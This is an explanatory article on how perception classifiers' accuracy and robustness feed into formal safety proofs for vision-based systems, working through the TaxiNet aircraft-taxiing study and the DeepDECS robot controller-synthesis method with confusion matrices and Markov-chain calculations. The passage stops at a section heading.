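# Do more accurate and more robust classifiers give stronger formal safety guarantees for vision-based cyber-physical systems?

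## Where does the classifier enter a safety proof?

A cyber-physical system uses software to sense and control a physical process, as in an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway or a car that brakes for an obstacle. Many of these systems use a neural network to estimate from camera images where the machine is or what lies ahead of it. A network that assigns each image to one of a finite number of states or classes is a *perception classifier*. Its developers usually judge it by accuracy, the share of test images it labels correctly, and sometimes by robustness, the stability of its answer when the image changes slightly. Safety engineers need a *system-level guarantee*, which is a statement about the behaviour of the whole machine, proved under listed assumptions. For example, they might prove that the aircraft leaves the taxiway with probability below 0.001 during its next thirty control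 steps.

Accuracy is the share of individual images classified correctly, but a safety guarantee must also cover how the system behaves after a misclassification. Some mistakes are harmless, while others can steer an aircraft off the pavement. Whether a better classifier gives a stronger guarantee therefore depends on how the proof accounts for its mistakes.

### The closed loop

An experimental Boeing system for guiding aircraft along taxiways recurs throughout this literature. A camera on the aircraft photographs the taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet reads the photograph and estimates two quantities: the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres, and the heading error, which is its angle to that line. A controller takes the two estimates and chooses an action, for instance to go straight or to turn left. The aircraft moves, its true position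 changes, and the camera photographs the taxiway from the new position. Engineers call this cycle a *closed loop*. If s is the true state of the aircraft, one turn of the loop is

next state = f(s, g(p(c(s)))),

where c is the camera, p the perception network, g the controller and f the dynamics, meaning the physics of how the aircraft responds to an action.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, analysed a simplified version of this system against two requirements from their industrial partner: the aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of it. Both requirements concern the true state s, which the network's estimates affect only through the actions they cause.

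### Why proofs rarely start from the pixels

The most direct proof would treat the camera, network, controller and physics as one mathematical object and show that no image the camera could take leads to an accident. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why this is hard. First, no equation maps a physical state to the image a camera would take there. Second, even with such an equation, a verifier would have to propagate a whole set of possible states through thousands of pixels and many network layers, enlarging the set a little at each layer so that it leaves out no possible outcome. After several passes through the control loop, the enlarged set can include accidents that the real system would never have.

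Analysing the network alone is already hard in the worst case. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a verification tool of that name, considers networks of ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Its appendix proves that deciding whether such a network has an input and output that satisfy given linear constraints is NP-complete, so every known algorithm can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

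Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, represent the current state of the art. They verified a simulated car that must brake before an obstacle, using greyscale images of 32 × 32 pixels. They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells, proved 6,536 of them safe and found a failure in each of the other 3,464. The computation took 1,043 hours on a high-end graphics processor. TaxiNet reads colour images of 360 × 200 pixels, about two hundred times as many numbers per image. The proof for the car also uses a second neural network, trained to generate images, in place of the camera, and no formal guarantee links that network to a real camera.

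In one of their comparisons, on a colour version of the task, the verifier proved fewer cells safe with the more accurate perception network for the same computing budget. The larger network had a mean distance error of 0.166 metres, against 0.384 for the much smaller one. Given about ten processor-hours for each, the verifier proved only 10 cells safe with the larger network and 120 with the smaller. Part of this gap comes from the larger network's attention layers, which verifiers still handle poorly.

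Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, sort the available methods into three families. The first verifies the network itself together with a model of the sensor, as above. The second sets a perception contract, a set of allowed estimates for each true state that keeps the system safe. The third replaces the camera and the network with probabilities, and this is where a classifier's measured accuracy enters the proof.

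### Replacing the camera and network with a table

The replacement is a map α, the *perception abstraction*. For a true state s and an estimate s′,

α(s, s′) = the probability that the network reports s′ when the true state is s.

The map needs probabilities even if the network is deterministic, because one position on the taxiway can produce many images as light, weather and camera faults vary. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) models this variation by giving the sensor a second, random input from the environment, whose distribution is unknown. The abstraction reduces this variation to one probability for each pair of states. With K states it has K × K entries, however many parameters the network has, and an engineer can build it without looking inside the network.

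The entries come from a *confusion matrix*, a table that counts, for each true class, how often the classifier reports each class. Take an invented classifier that reports only whether the aircraft is "centred" or "drifted", and an invented test set of 1,000 images:

| True state | Reported centred | Reported drifted | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Drifted | 20 | 80 | 100 |

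*Overall accuracy* is the number of correct reports divided by the number of images: (855 + 80) / 1,000 = 93.5%. *Per-class accuracy* is the same fraction within one row, which gives 95% for centred images and 80% for drifted ones. Dividing every count by its row total gives the estimate of α:

- α(centred, centred) = 855/900 = 0.95 and α(centred, drifted) = 45/900 = 0.05
- α(drifted, centred) = 20/100 = 0.20 and α(drifted, drifted) = 80/100 = 0.80

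Overall accuracy depends on the mixture of images in the test set as well as on the classifier. With 500 images of each kind and the same error rates, this classifier would score 87.5%, and α would not change at all. (Some authors lay the table out the other way. In Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, the columns hold the true classes, so each column sums to one.)

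Everything that follows depends on two assumptions that Păsăreanu and colleagues state. The test images for each state must be independent samples of what the camera will see in that state, and the distribution of those images must stay fixed over time. If the images seen in operation differ from those in the test set, a problem known as *distribution shift*, the table can no longer be assumed to hold for the aircraft.

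### From the table to a probability of failure

A *discrete-time Markov chain* is a model with finitely many states in which the next state depends only on the current one, with fixed probabilities. Formally it consists of a finite set of states S, an initial state s₀, and a function P that gives the probability P(s, t) of moving from s to t in one step, with the probabilities out of each state adding up to one. The closed loop becomes such a chain once α has replaced the camera and network. If the controller and dynamics are deterministic, each estimate s′ leads to exactly one next state, so

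P(s, t) = the sum of α(s, s′) over all estimates s′ for which f(s, g(s′)) = t.

To continue the invented example, suppose the controller goes straight when the network reports "centred" and makes a correction when it reports "drifted". A correction brings a drifted aircraft back to the line, but it pushes a centred aircraft off it. A drifted aircraft that goes straight leaves the taxiway. (The example ignores which side of the line the aircraft is on.) The chain then has three states:

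- from *centred*, the aircraft stays centred with probability 0.95 and becomes drifted with probability 0.05;
- from *drifted*, it returns to centred with probability 0.80 and enters *error* with probability 0.20;
- from *error*, it never leaves.

*Probabilistic model checking* means computing exactly, from such a model, the probability that a stated event occurs. Programs such as PRISM and Storm do this for large chains. The user writes the event in a formal language, and the query relevant here is

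P=?[F error],

in which P=? asks for a probability and F stands for "eventually". In words: what is the probability that the system sooner or later reaches the error state? Queries of this kind are much easier to write than requirements on the network. As Badithela and colleagues point out, anyone can specify that a car should keep 5 metres from obstacles, while nobody can realistically specify in terms of pixels what a correct perception of the scene would be.

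A chain this small needs no software. Let x be the probability of eventually reaching error from *centred*, and y the same probability from *drifted*. Taking one step from each state gives

x = 0.95x + 0.05y
y = 0.80x + 0.20.

The first equation reduces to x = y. Substituting this into the second gives 0.20x = 0.20, so x = 1. An aircraft that taxis forever under this controller is certain to leave the taxiway, because eventually a false alarm will come just before a missed drift.

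That answer is correct and not very useful, since no aircraft taxis for ever. Practical analyses limit the number of steps, as Păsăreanu and colleagues do. Write xₙ and yₙ for the probabilities of reaching error within n steps. Both are zero for n = 0, and each further step uses the same equations:

xₙ = 0.95xₙ₋₁ + 0.05yₙ₋₁
yₙ = 0.80xₙ₋₁ + 0.20.

| Steps allowed | Error probability from centred | Error probability from drifted |
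|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.208 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.223 |
| 10 | 0.084 | 0.260 |

The value for two steps from the centre line is the probability of a false alarm followed by a miss, 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01. The calculation uses the row-by-row error rates, not the overall accuracy of 93.5%, and the effect of each error depends on how the controller and the aircraft respond to it. The chain also draws each estimate independently of the previous one, which would be wrong if, for example, a patch of glare caused errors several times in a row.

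### Robust does not mean correct

Robustness has several meanings, and the one that matters for these proofs is *local robustness*. Let f now stand for the classifier and x for an input, written as a list of numbers. Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*, call the classifier ε-locally robust at x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖₂ ≤ ε.

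The double bars denote the straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers. The definition means that changing the input by less than ε does not affect the answer. It applies to one input at a time, so a classifier can be locally robust at one image and fragile at another.

Correctness is a separate condition from robustness. It requires that f(x) = f*(x), where f*(x) is the true class. The definition of robustness does not involve the true class, so a robust answer can be wrong. In the extreme case, a network that reports "centred" for every image is locally robust at every input, for every ε, and scores 90% overall on the invented test set. But it misses every drift, so an aircraft that starts in the drifted state is certain to leave the taxiway on the first step. An aircraft that starts on the line never leaves it in this model, because only a needless correction can move it under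 the invented dynamics. Adding a single gust of wind to the model would undo that result, so a guarantee can look excellent because the model omits disturbances that a real aircraft would face.

Local robustness is still useful evidence. Calinescu and colleagues treat an input that passes the robustness test as one the network has probably classified correctly, and they let the controller act more boldly after such inputs. A check like this, made on each input during operation, is a *run-time guard*. A separate confusion matrix for the passing images can show empirically how much more often the network is right when the guard passes. Calinescu and colleagues also state that verifying the network alone cannot establish a system-level property, because it leaves out the controller and the physics.

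### Four meanings of "stronger"

Researchers in this field use "stronger guarantee" in at least four ways, so the question of whether a better classifier gives a stronger guarantee is ambiguous until "stronger" is defined.

The most obvious kind of stronger guarantee is a *lower proved failure probability*. If the classifier in the example missed 10% of drifts instead of 20%, the two-step failure probability from the centre line would fall from 0.010 to 0.005. The taxiing study uses this measure to compare its models with and without a run-time guard.

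A guarantee can also have a *narrower confidence interval*. The entries of α are estimates from a finite test set, and the invented matrix contains only 100 drifted images. With 20 misses in 100, the usual normal approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.12 to 0.28 for the true miss rate. Even if the false-alarm rate were known exactly, the two-step failure probability could then be anywhere from 0.006 to 0.014. More test images would narrow that range without changing the classifier. A poor classifier with a huge test set can have a very narrow interval around a high failure probability.

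Both of these take the controller as given. Controller synthesis, which Calinescu and colleagues study, searches for a controller that meets the requirements. In their running example, a mobile robot must finish its journey without a collision with probability at least 0.9, and it must not spend too much time waiting. If the network cannot distinguish danger from safety, the designer has to choose between collisions and delay. Here a stronger guarantee means that a suitable controller exists for more requirements, including some that no controller could meet with a worse network.

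Finally, a guarantee can be stronger because it is *valid under more conditions*. Watson and colleagues split the TaxiNet images by lighting and found that the network estimated heading correctly for 91.25% of bright images and 53.87% of dark ones. A failure probability computed from only the bright images does not apply to taxiing after sunset. Watson and colleagues therefore build a separate α for each lighting condition and derive bounds that hold for any order in which the conditions occur. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* adds a later step in which engineers test the finished guarantee against deployment data. Extending a guarantee from daylight to darkness will often raise its bound on the failure probability, so a guarantee that covers more conditions can be weaker in the most obvious sense.

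## What did the aircraft taxiing study find?

In their 2023 case study, Păsăreanu and colleagues did this kind of calculation for Boeing's experimental taxiing system. Boeing supplied the two requirements (the 8-metre and 35-degree limits) and 11,108 taxiway images with known positions and headings. The researchers built two Markov chains. In one, the aircraft acts on every estimate from TaxiNet. In the other, a run-time guard rejects suspicious images and the camera takes new ones. The guarded aircraft was less likely to break either requirement, and they concluded that a more accurate network makes the system safer. Their results show that rejecting bad images helps in the model, but they did not test whether a more accurate network would help.

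### Fifteen states

TaxiNet is a regression network, so it outputs numbers rather than classes. Its estimates are off by an average of 1.185 metres and 7.86 degrees. The controller in the model handles only a finite number of cases, so the authors divided the outputs into five positions and three headings and treated TaxiNet as a classifier.

| True class | Range | Images | Classified correctly |
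|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | −8 to −4.8 m | 398 | 25.4% |
| Left | −4.8 to −1.6 m | 2,693 | 36.8% |
| Centre | −1.6 to 1.6 m | 4,084 | 84.2% |
| Right | 1.6 to 4.8 m | 3,304 | 65.8% |
| Far right | 4.8 to 8 m | 629 | 35.6% |
| Heading left | −35 to −11.67° | 2,101 | 95.7% |
| Heading straight | −11.67 to 11.66° | 7,035 | 67.5% |
| Heading right | 11.66 to 35° | 1,972 | 51.6% |

Overall, TaxiNet classified position correctly in 62.39% of the images and heading correctly in 69.99%. The authors attribute the good result on the centre line to training images that mostly show the aircraft following it. They suggest the camera's position may explain why TaxiNet recognises a left heading much more often than a right one.

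Five positions and three headings make 15 states. An aircraft that crosses either limit enters an error state. TaxiNet's outputs always fall within the limits, so it never predicts an error state, but the aircraft can still reach one.

### From the heading counts to the Markov chain

The confusion matrix for heading supplies one part of the perception abstraction α:

| True heading | Reported left | Reported straight | Reported right | Total |
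|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 | 91 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Straight | 2,139 | 4,748 | 148 | 7,035 |
| Right | 211 | 744 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

Dividing the "straight" row by its total gives the probabilities of each report when the aircraft is in fact heading straight:

- α(straight, left) = 2,139/7,035 = 0.304
- α(straight, straight) = 4,748/7,035 = 0.675
- α(straight, right) = 148/7,035 = 0.021

In the authors' PRISM code, this row becomes a single instruction: whenever the true heading is straight, the program draws the estimated heading with these three probabilities. It draws the estimated position in the same way from a separate position matrix. The controller then looks up an action:

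| Estimated position | Estimated heading left | Estimated heading straight | Estimated heading right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or far left | Turn right | Turn right | Go straight |
| Centre | Turn right | Go straight | Turn left |
| Right or far right | Go straight | Turn left | Turn left |

The action changes the aircraft's true state by fixed rules. If the aircraft is heading straight, a turn changes its heading by one class and moves it one position in the direction of the turn. If it is heading left or right, going straight moves it one position further that way, while a turn in the opposite direction straightens it without moving it sideways. Turning left while already heading left, or right while already heading right, takes its heading past 35 degrees. The aircraft leaves the taxiway when it moves outwards from a far-left or far-right position.

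With perfect perception, an aircraft that starts centred and straight would keep going straight, so every failure in this model begins with a perception error. TaxiNet classified 211 of the 1,972 right-heading images (10.7%) as left-heading, which is dangerous because the controller corrects an apparent left heading by turning right. The authors remark that TaxiNet makes no "blatant" errors, such as mistaking the left of the centre line for the right. This is nearly true for position, where the matrix contains eight such images, but not for heading.

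### How the guard works

The guard consists of rules about the values of neurons inside the network. To find these rules, the authors recorded neuron activity in three of TaxiNet's last layers (100, 50 and 10 neurons) on a separate set of 5,554 images. They marked an image as a misprediction if the estimate was wrong by more than 1 metre or more than 5 degrees. A decision-tree program called Prophecy then searched for combinations of neuron values that occurred only in mispredictions. One rule combines eight inequalities, such as "neuron 85 of the first layer is at most −0.998", and covers 755 images, all mispredictions. The authors kept the rules that covered many images.

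During operation, the system checks these rules as the network processes each image. If no rule matches, the controller uses the estimate. If a rule matches, the system rejects the estimate and the camera takes another image. After ten rejections in a row, the system aborts and hands over to a fail-safe such as the pilot. Unlike the perception abstraction, the guard requires access to the network's internals.

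On the 11,108 images, the guard passed 9,125, or 82.1%, and rejected 1,983. TaxiNet was more accurate on the images that passed:

| Measure | All images | Images that pass the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Position accuracy | 62.39% | 65.78% |
| Heading accuracy | 69.99% | 76% |
| Mean position error | 1.185 m | 1.07 m |
| Mean heading error | 7.86° | 6.39° |

The improvement was not uniform. Accuracy on the centre line rose from 84.2% to 90.9%, but accuracy for the "right" position fell from 65.8% to 62.8%. (The published matrix for the guarded images gives 2,984 correct reports on the centre line. This is probably a misprint for 2,894, which fits both the row total and the printed probability.)

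The authors mention local robustness as another possible guard, but they did not test it because they had no access to the training data and the available tools did not suit TaxiNet's numerical outputs or type of neuron. The study therefore provides no evidence about robustness. In the slides for a talk about this work, *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Pasareanu recommends robustness checks as guards against adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a network.

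### Heading failure within two actions

The published probabilities, controller and dynamics are enough to work out the first few steps by hand. The figures in this calculation are not in the paper, but they follow from the code in its appendix.

Suppose the aircraft starts centred and straight. The quickest way to fail is to turn twice in the same direction. The controller makes a needless right turn if TaxiNet reports "centre" and "left heading", or if it reports a position to the left together with a left or straight heading. Without the guard, this has probability

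0.842 × 0.304 + 0.010 × (0.675 + 0.304) = 0.266.

The aircraft is now to the right of the centre line and heading right. It turns right again if TaxiNet makes the same kinds of report in this new state:

0.339 × 0.107 + 0.001 × (0.377 + 0.107) = 0.0368.

Multiplying the two gives 0.0098. The mirror-image route, two left turns, adds only about 0.000005, because TaxiNet almost never misreads a left heading in the dangerous direction. The same calculation with the guarded matrices gives:

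| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Needless right turn from the start | 0.266 | 0.237 |
| Another right turn after that | 0.0368 | 0.0181 |
| Heading failure within two actions | 0.98% | 0.43% |

The guard more than halves the risk, and nearly all of this gain comes from one cell of the heading matrix. The share of right-heading images that TaxiNet classifies as heading left drops from 10.7% to 4.8%. The initial mistake, a needless right turn, becomes only slightly rarer. The guard also lowers accuracy for the "right" position, which offsets some of the gain because TaxiNet now classifies more of those images as "centre", where a false left heading triggers a right turn. If the guard had left that row of the position matrix unchanged, the failure probability would have been 0.39% instead of 0.43%. These effects are not visible in the overall heading accuracy, which rises from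 70% to 76%.

### Longer runs and confidence intervals

Păsăreanu and colleagues plot their own results as curves of failure probability over different time horizons. For both requirements, the guarded aircraft has a lower failure probability than the unguarded one. The table below continues the hand calculation from the same code. Its last row corresponds to N = 30 in the PRISM model, which allows 29 actions.

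| Actions | Heading failure, no guard | Heading failure, guard | Off taxiway, no guard | Off taxiway, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98% | 0.43% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.71% | 0.76% | 0.91% | 0.40% |
| 29 | about 25% | about 13% | about 21% | about 14% |

Over 29 actions, the probability that the modelled aircraft fails in one way or the other is about 47% without the guard and 27% with it. The guard reduces the risk by a smaller factor than it does over two actions, and both probabilities are far too high for an aircraft.

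Păsăreanu and colleagues give some reasons not to read such numbers literally. In the published version, they explain that a planner divides the route into waypoints and the system steers only from one waypoint to the next, so a short horizon is enough. They also describe their result as an "average-case" analysis. Boeing's system was at an early stage, and the company cared more about the trends than the exact probabilities. It had begun to retrain TaxiNet in response to the confusion matrices, which is a reasonable use of the model because the matrices show which classes need more training images.

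The authors also calculated confidence intervals with a tool called FACT, which could not handle more than three actions within two hours. They plotted the intervals at confidence levels from 95% to 99%, on scales that end at 4% for leaving the taxiway and 6% for heading failure. The intervals are narrower for the guarded aircraft.

This comparison may exaggerate the benefit of the guard. TaxiNet classified 40 of the centre-line images as "left" and 604 as "right", but the code listing for the unguarded intervals swaps these counts. If FACT ran that listing, it analysed an aircraft that makes many more needless right turns. Over three actions, the swap would raise the probability of leaving the taxiway from 0.91% to 1.37% and the probability of heading failure from 1.71% to 2.52%. The PRISM model has the counts in the correct order, so the swap does not affect the curves.

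### Selecting inputs or improving the network

The authors write that "improved accuracy of the DNN [deep neural network] translates into improved safety". But both of their models contain the same network, TaxiNet. The guard changes which images the controller acts on but doesn't change TaxiNet's output for any image.

The difference is easy to write down. For a true state s, let β be the share of images that pass the guard. Then

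α(s, s′) = β × α_pass(s, s′) + (1 − β) × α_reject(s, s′),

where α_pass and α_reject are the report probabilities for passing and rejected images. Installing the guard replaces α with α_pass. Retraining the network would change α itself, and the new network would still have to answer the images that the guard now throws away.

Subtracting the guarded heading matrix from the unguarded one shows what those images were:

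| True heading | Rejected images | Of these, correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 110 | 108 |
| Straight | 1,497 | 723 |
| Right | 376 | 9 |

The guard was extremely good at catching errors on right-heading images, where errors matter most for safety. On left-heading images, almost all the answers it rejected were correct. Overall, 840 of the 1,983 rejected images had the correct heading class. This can happen because the rules were designed to detect errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees, and an estimate can be that far off and still fall in the correct class.

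The authors' inference has some merit. The Markov chain contains only the probabilities, so it would give practically the same result for an unguarded network that achieved α_pass on all images. That network would be more accurate than TaxiNet and, in this model, safer. But another network could reach 76% heading accuracy with its errors in different cells, and the two-action calculation shows how much a single cell can affect the result. A later section examines that possibility using altered versions of these matrices.

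The guarded aircraft can also try again with a new image after a rejection, which retraining alone does not allow. In the model, each new image has an independent 82.1% chance of passing, and the aircraft does not move between attempts. Ten rejections in a row therefore have a probability of 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million, which is why the authors found aborts to be so rare. In reality, a second photograph from the same spot in the same light will look much like the first. In the extreme case where the guard always gives repeated images the same result, the system would abort at the first step with a probability of 17.9%. The guard's benefit would then require frequent handovers to the pilot.

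A companion paper, *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), compared a less accurate and a more accurate version of TaxiNet on a different measure, the calculated probability that a monitor stops the aircraft. The paper uses the controller and the dynamics to derive which sequences of estimates can never lead to a failure, and the monitor stops the aircraft as soon as the estimates depart from those sequences. As the run gets longer, the probability of a stop approaches 1 for both versions, but it grows much more slowly for the more accurate one.

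In that model, neither version can cause a failure, because the monitor always stops the aircraft first. The safety guarantee is therefore the same for both and does not depend on accuracy. The more accurate network improved availability, allowing the aircraft to taxi for longer without interruption, in the only direct comparison of two TaxiNets.

### Simplifications in the model

Dividing the outputs into classes makes accuracy a rough measure of how wrong an estimate is. An error of 20 centimetres counts as a misclassification if it crosses a class boundary, while an error of 3 metres counts as correct if the true and estimated positions are both in the centre class, which is 3.2 metres wide. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) keeps this scheme, again using 15 states, with simulated images and a newly trained network. Akinwande and colleagues instead use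 a taxiing model with continuous position and heading, in which the controller calculates a steering angle from a weighted sum of the two estimated errors.

The dynamics are equally coarse. Each action has one outcome, the model ignores speed, and a single turn moves the aircraft a whole position class sideways. A real aircraft would drift gradually, and the controller would receive many more images before the drift became dangerous. These extra images could make the real system safer than the model if the errors on them are independent, but the benefit could be much smaller if the errors persist from one image to the next.

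Finally, the model draws the position and heading errors independently, so the two-action calculation multiplies 0.339 by 0.107 to get the probability that TaxiNet reports "centre" and "left heading" together. If dark images tend to make both estimates wrong at once, the true probability could be quite different. The authors acknowledge that a joint matrix for position and heading would be more precise.

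Watson and colleagues later built such joint matrices from the same Boeing images. With bright and dark images pooled, they obtained a failure probability of at most 0.307 over forty steps for an aircraft with at least a 90% chance of starting centred and straight. Extending the hand calculation for the independent model to forty actions gives nearly 0.6, even though that aircraft always starts centred and straight. The two models may differ in other details, so the independence assumption may not explain the whole gap. Even so, how the analyst tabulates the same network's errors may affect the calculated risk as much as adding the guard does.

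## What did the controller synthesis study prove?

DeepDECS is a method for designing a controller around an imperfect classifier. Unlike the taxiing guard, which discards suspicious images, it keeps every classifier answer and gives the controller the results of one or more checks on that answer. The controller can then respond differently to a doubtful "all clear" than to a well-supported one. *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2022) first described the method, and a revised journal version followed in 2024.

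The authors proved that an extra check can never make the best achievable controller worse if the error probabilities in the model are right. The theorem concerns how much information the controller has about one network's answers. It does not compare two networks, so it does not show that a more accurate or more robust network makes a system safer.

### Stage 1: splitting the test data

DeepDECS starts with a trained classifier, a test set and n checks, each of which gives every input a pass or a fail. The results can combine in 2ⁿ ways, and the method builds a confusion matrix for each combination, so two checks produce four matrices and no checks leave one ordinary matrix. Calinescu and colleagues call the checks "verification techniques", but a pass means only that the classifier's answer is probably right.

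They used two checks:

- **Confidence.** The classifier gives each class a score and reports the class with the highest one. Raw scores are poor estimates of probability, so the authors first calibrated them, which means adjusting them to match how often the classifier is right. An input passes if its highest calibrated score is at least 0.8.
- **Local robustness.** A method called GloRo Net adds a layer to the network that bounds how fast its output can change as the input changes. An input passes if this bound proves that the network is locally robust there for a distance of ε = 0.05.

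In the running example, a mobile robot travels between waypoints while another moving agent may cross its path. At each waypoint, a small network reports whether the robot is on a collision course. The published matrices for the confidence check are:

| Check | True situation | Reported "collision" | Reported "clear" | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Collision course | 2,302 | 180 | 93% |
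| Pass | Clear | 1,266 | 25,095 | 95% |
| Fail | Collision course | 2,786 | 353 | 89% |
| Fail | Clear | 8,447 | 8,571 | 50% |

When the way is clear, the network is right 95% of the time if the check passes and no more than half the time if it fails. The check makes much less difference on real collision courses.

The journal article converts these counts into probabilities in two incompatible ways. Its general formula (equation 11) is

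p(k, k′, v) = C_v[k, k′] / (number of test inputs whose true class is k),

where C_v is the matrix for check result v. This is a joint probability: the chance that the network reports k′ *and* the check gives v, when the true class is k. The worked example instead divides by the number of class-k inputs that have check result v, which gives the accuracy within each check result.

| True situation | Report | Check | Joint probability | Within check result |
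|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision course | Collision | Pass | 0.410 | 0.93 |
| Collision course | Clear | Pass | 0.032 | 0.07 |
| Collision course | Collision | Fail | 0.496 | 0.89 |
| Collision course | Clear | Fail | 0.063 | 0.11 |
| Clear | Collision | Pass | 0.029 | 0.05 |
| Clear | Clear | Pass | 0.579 | 0.95 |
| Clear | Collision | Fail | 0.195 | 0.50 |
| Clear | Clear | Fail | 0.198 | 0.50 |

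For each true situation, the joint probabilities add up to 1, apart from rounding, as a Markov chain requires. The figures in the last column add up to 2, so they cannot be used as transition probabilities. They also omit how often each kind of input fails the check, which is useful to the controller. Inputs on a collision course fail 56% of the time and clear ones only 39%, so a failed check is a sign of danger.

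The example contains two other discrepancies. One fraction uses 242 where the matrix has 180. The article also describes a data set of 20,000 points, half of them collisions, with 20% set aside for testing. That would give 4,000 test inputs, but the matrices contain 49,000, of which 11% are collision courses.

### Stage 2: adding the errors to a model

The second stage takes a Markov chain that an engineer has written as if perception were perfect. In the robot's chain, another agent is nearby with probability 0.8, and if so, the robot is on a collision course with probability 0.25. The robot then either proceeds or waits for 5 time units and looks again. Travelling to the next waypoint takes 9.95 time units, and proceeding on a collision course adds 2.57.

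The study's program adds the network's report and the check result to each state of this chain. Whenever the original model draws a true situation, the extended model also draws a report and a check result, using the joint probabilities. For example, the probability that the robot is on a collision course, the network reports "clear" and the check passes is 0.25 × 0.032 = 0.008. The controller's choice may depend on the report and the check result but not on the true situation. The construction respects this limit and always produces a valid Markov chain (Theorem 1 in the paper).

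Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the robot is on a collision course, given what the controller can observe:

| Report | Check | Share of observations | Probability of a collision course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Pass | 12% | 82% |
| Collision | Fail | 27% | 46% |
| Clear | Fail | 16% | 10% |
| Clear | Pass | 44% | 2% |

Without the check, the controller could distinguish only two cases, with probabilities of 57% after "collision" and 4% after "clear".

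### Stage 3: searching for controllers

The robot's controller consists of a probability of waiting for each row of that table. Calinescu and colleagues tried every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which gives 11⁴ = 14,641 controllers with one check. For each controller, PRISM calculated the probability of a collision-free journey and the mean journey time. The researchers discarded controllers with a collision-free probability below 0.9 (the preprint required only 0.75). From the rest they kept the *Pareto optimal* controllers, meaning that no other controller improves on one objective without doing worse on the other. These form the *Pareto front*.

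The chain is small enough to solve by hand. Let a be the probability that the robot waits when it is on a collision course, and b the probability that it waits when another agent is nearby but harmless. Each time the robot looks, it proceeds into a collision with probability C and waits with probability W, where

C = 0.8 × 0.25 × (1 − a)
W = 0.8 × (0.25a + 0.75b).

After a wait the robot starts again, so

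probability of a collision = C / (1 − W)
mean time = 9.95 + (5W + 2.57C) / (1 − W).

The figures below are not in the paper, but they follow from its matrices and model.

| Controller | Collision-free | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Never waits | 80.0% | 10.5 |
| Waits after every "collision" report | 97.2% | 12.3 |
| Also waits after "clear" reports that fail the check | 98.8% | 14.0 |
| Reaches the same safety without the check | 98.8% | 22.6 |
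| Perfect perception | 100% | 11.2 |

Without the check, the controller has no way to identify doubtful "clear" reports, so it has to wait after about 83% of all "clear" reports to reach 98.8% safety, and the journey takes 60% longer. The check matters much less at the required 90%, where the fastest suitable controller takes 11.3 time units with it and 11.5 without.

This calculation counts a collision only when the robot proceeds on a collision course. The PRISM code in the article uses a flag that starts at "on collision course" and does not reset when the robot finds nobody nearby. As printed, this code would record a collision on at least 20% of journeys under any controller, so none could meet the 0.9 requirement. The article reports controllers that do meet it, so the experiments presumably used a different version of the code.

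### The theorems

A controller with perfect perception can match anything a network-based controller achieves (Theorem 2). In each true situation, the network-based controller takes each action with a fixed probability that depends on the network's errors. A controller that knows the true situation can choose actions at random with the same probabilities. Designers can use this result as a quick test, because if perfect perception cannot meet the requirements, no improvement to the network will help. In the robot model, for instance, no network can make every journey collision-free with a mean time below 11.2.

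According to Theorem 3, the reverse does not hold. If two true situations can produce the same report with the same check results, some perfect-perception controllers have no network-based equivalent. For example, the ideal robot always waits when it is on a collision course and never otherwise. But collision courses in the test data produced all four combinations of report and check result, so a network-based controller that always waits on a collision course would have to wait after every combination, even when the way is clear.

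Theorem 4 shows that if a controller with n checks meets the requirements, then for any check added to those n, there is a controller with n + 1 checks that also meets them and scores the same on every objective.

The proof constructs that controller. It takes the same actions as the old one whether the new check passes or fails. The new check divides each cell of the old confusion matrices into two, so

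p(k, k′, v) = p(k, k′, v and pass) + p(k, k′, v and fail).

In the robot example, the network misses 9.5% of collision courses, made up of 3.2% where the new check passes and 6.3% where it fails. Since the controller treats both cases alike, it takes each action with the same total probability as before in every true situation. Collision probability and journey time therefore stay the same. The best controller that uses the check must be at least as good as this one, so adding the check cannot make the best achievable result worse.

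Even a check that is consistently wrong can therefore help. If a programming error swapped "pass" and "fail" in the robot's confidence check, the new confusion matrices would show that "clear" reports are most reliable when the check fails, and the search would find controllers that wait after a pass. The paper's analogy is a weather service that always forecasts the opposite of what happens, whose regular users soon learn when to carry an umbrella. A check that passes inputs at random gives no information, so the best controller ignores it.

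The theorem assumes that the model contains the true probabilities. In practice they are estimated from test data, and every new check divides that data into smaller groups, which makes the estimates less certain. The estimate for the robot's most consequential error, a confident "clear" on a collision course, is already based on only 180 test inputs. The theorem also doesn't account for the time a check takes to run.

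Theorem 4 also does not cover retraining a network to make it more robust, which changes the confusion matrices. Both the old controller and the best controller for the retrained network may then perform worse. Comparing two networks requires a more general way to order classifiers by the information they provide.

### Results with one and two checks

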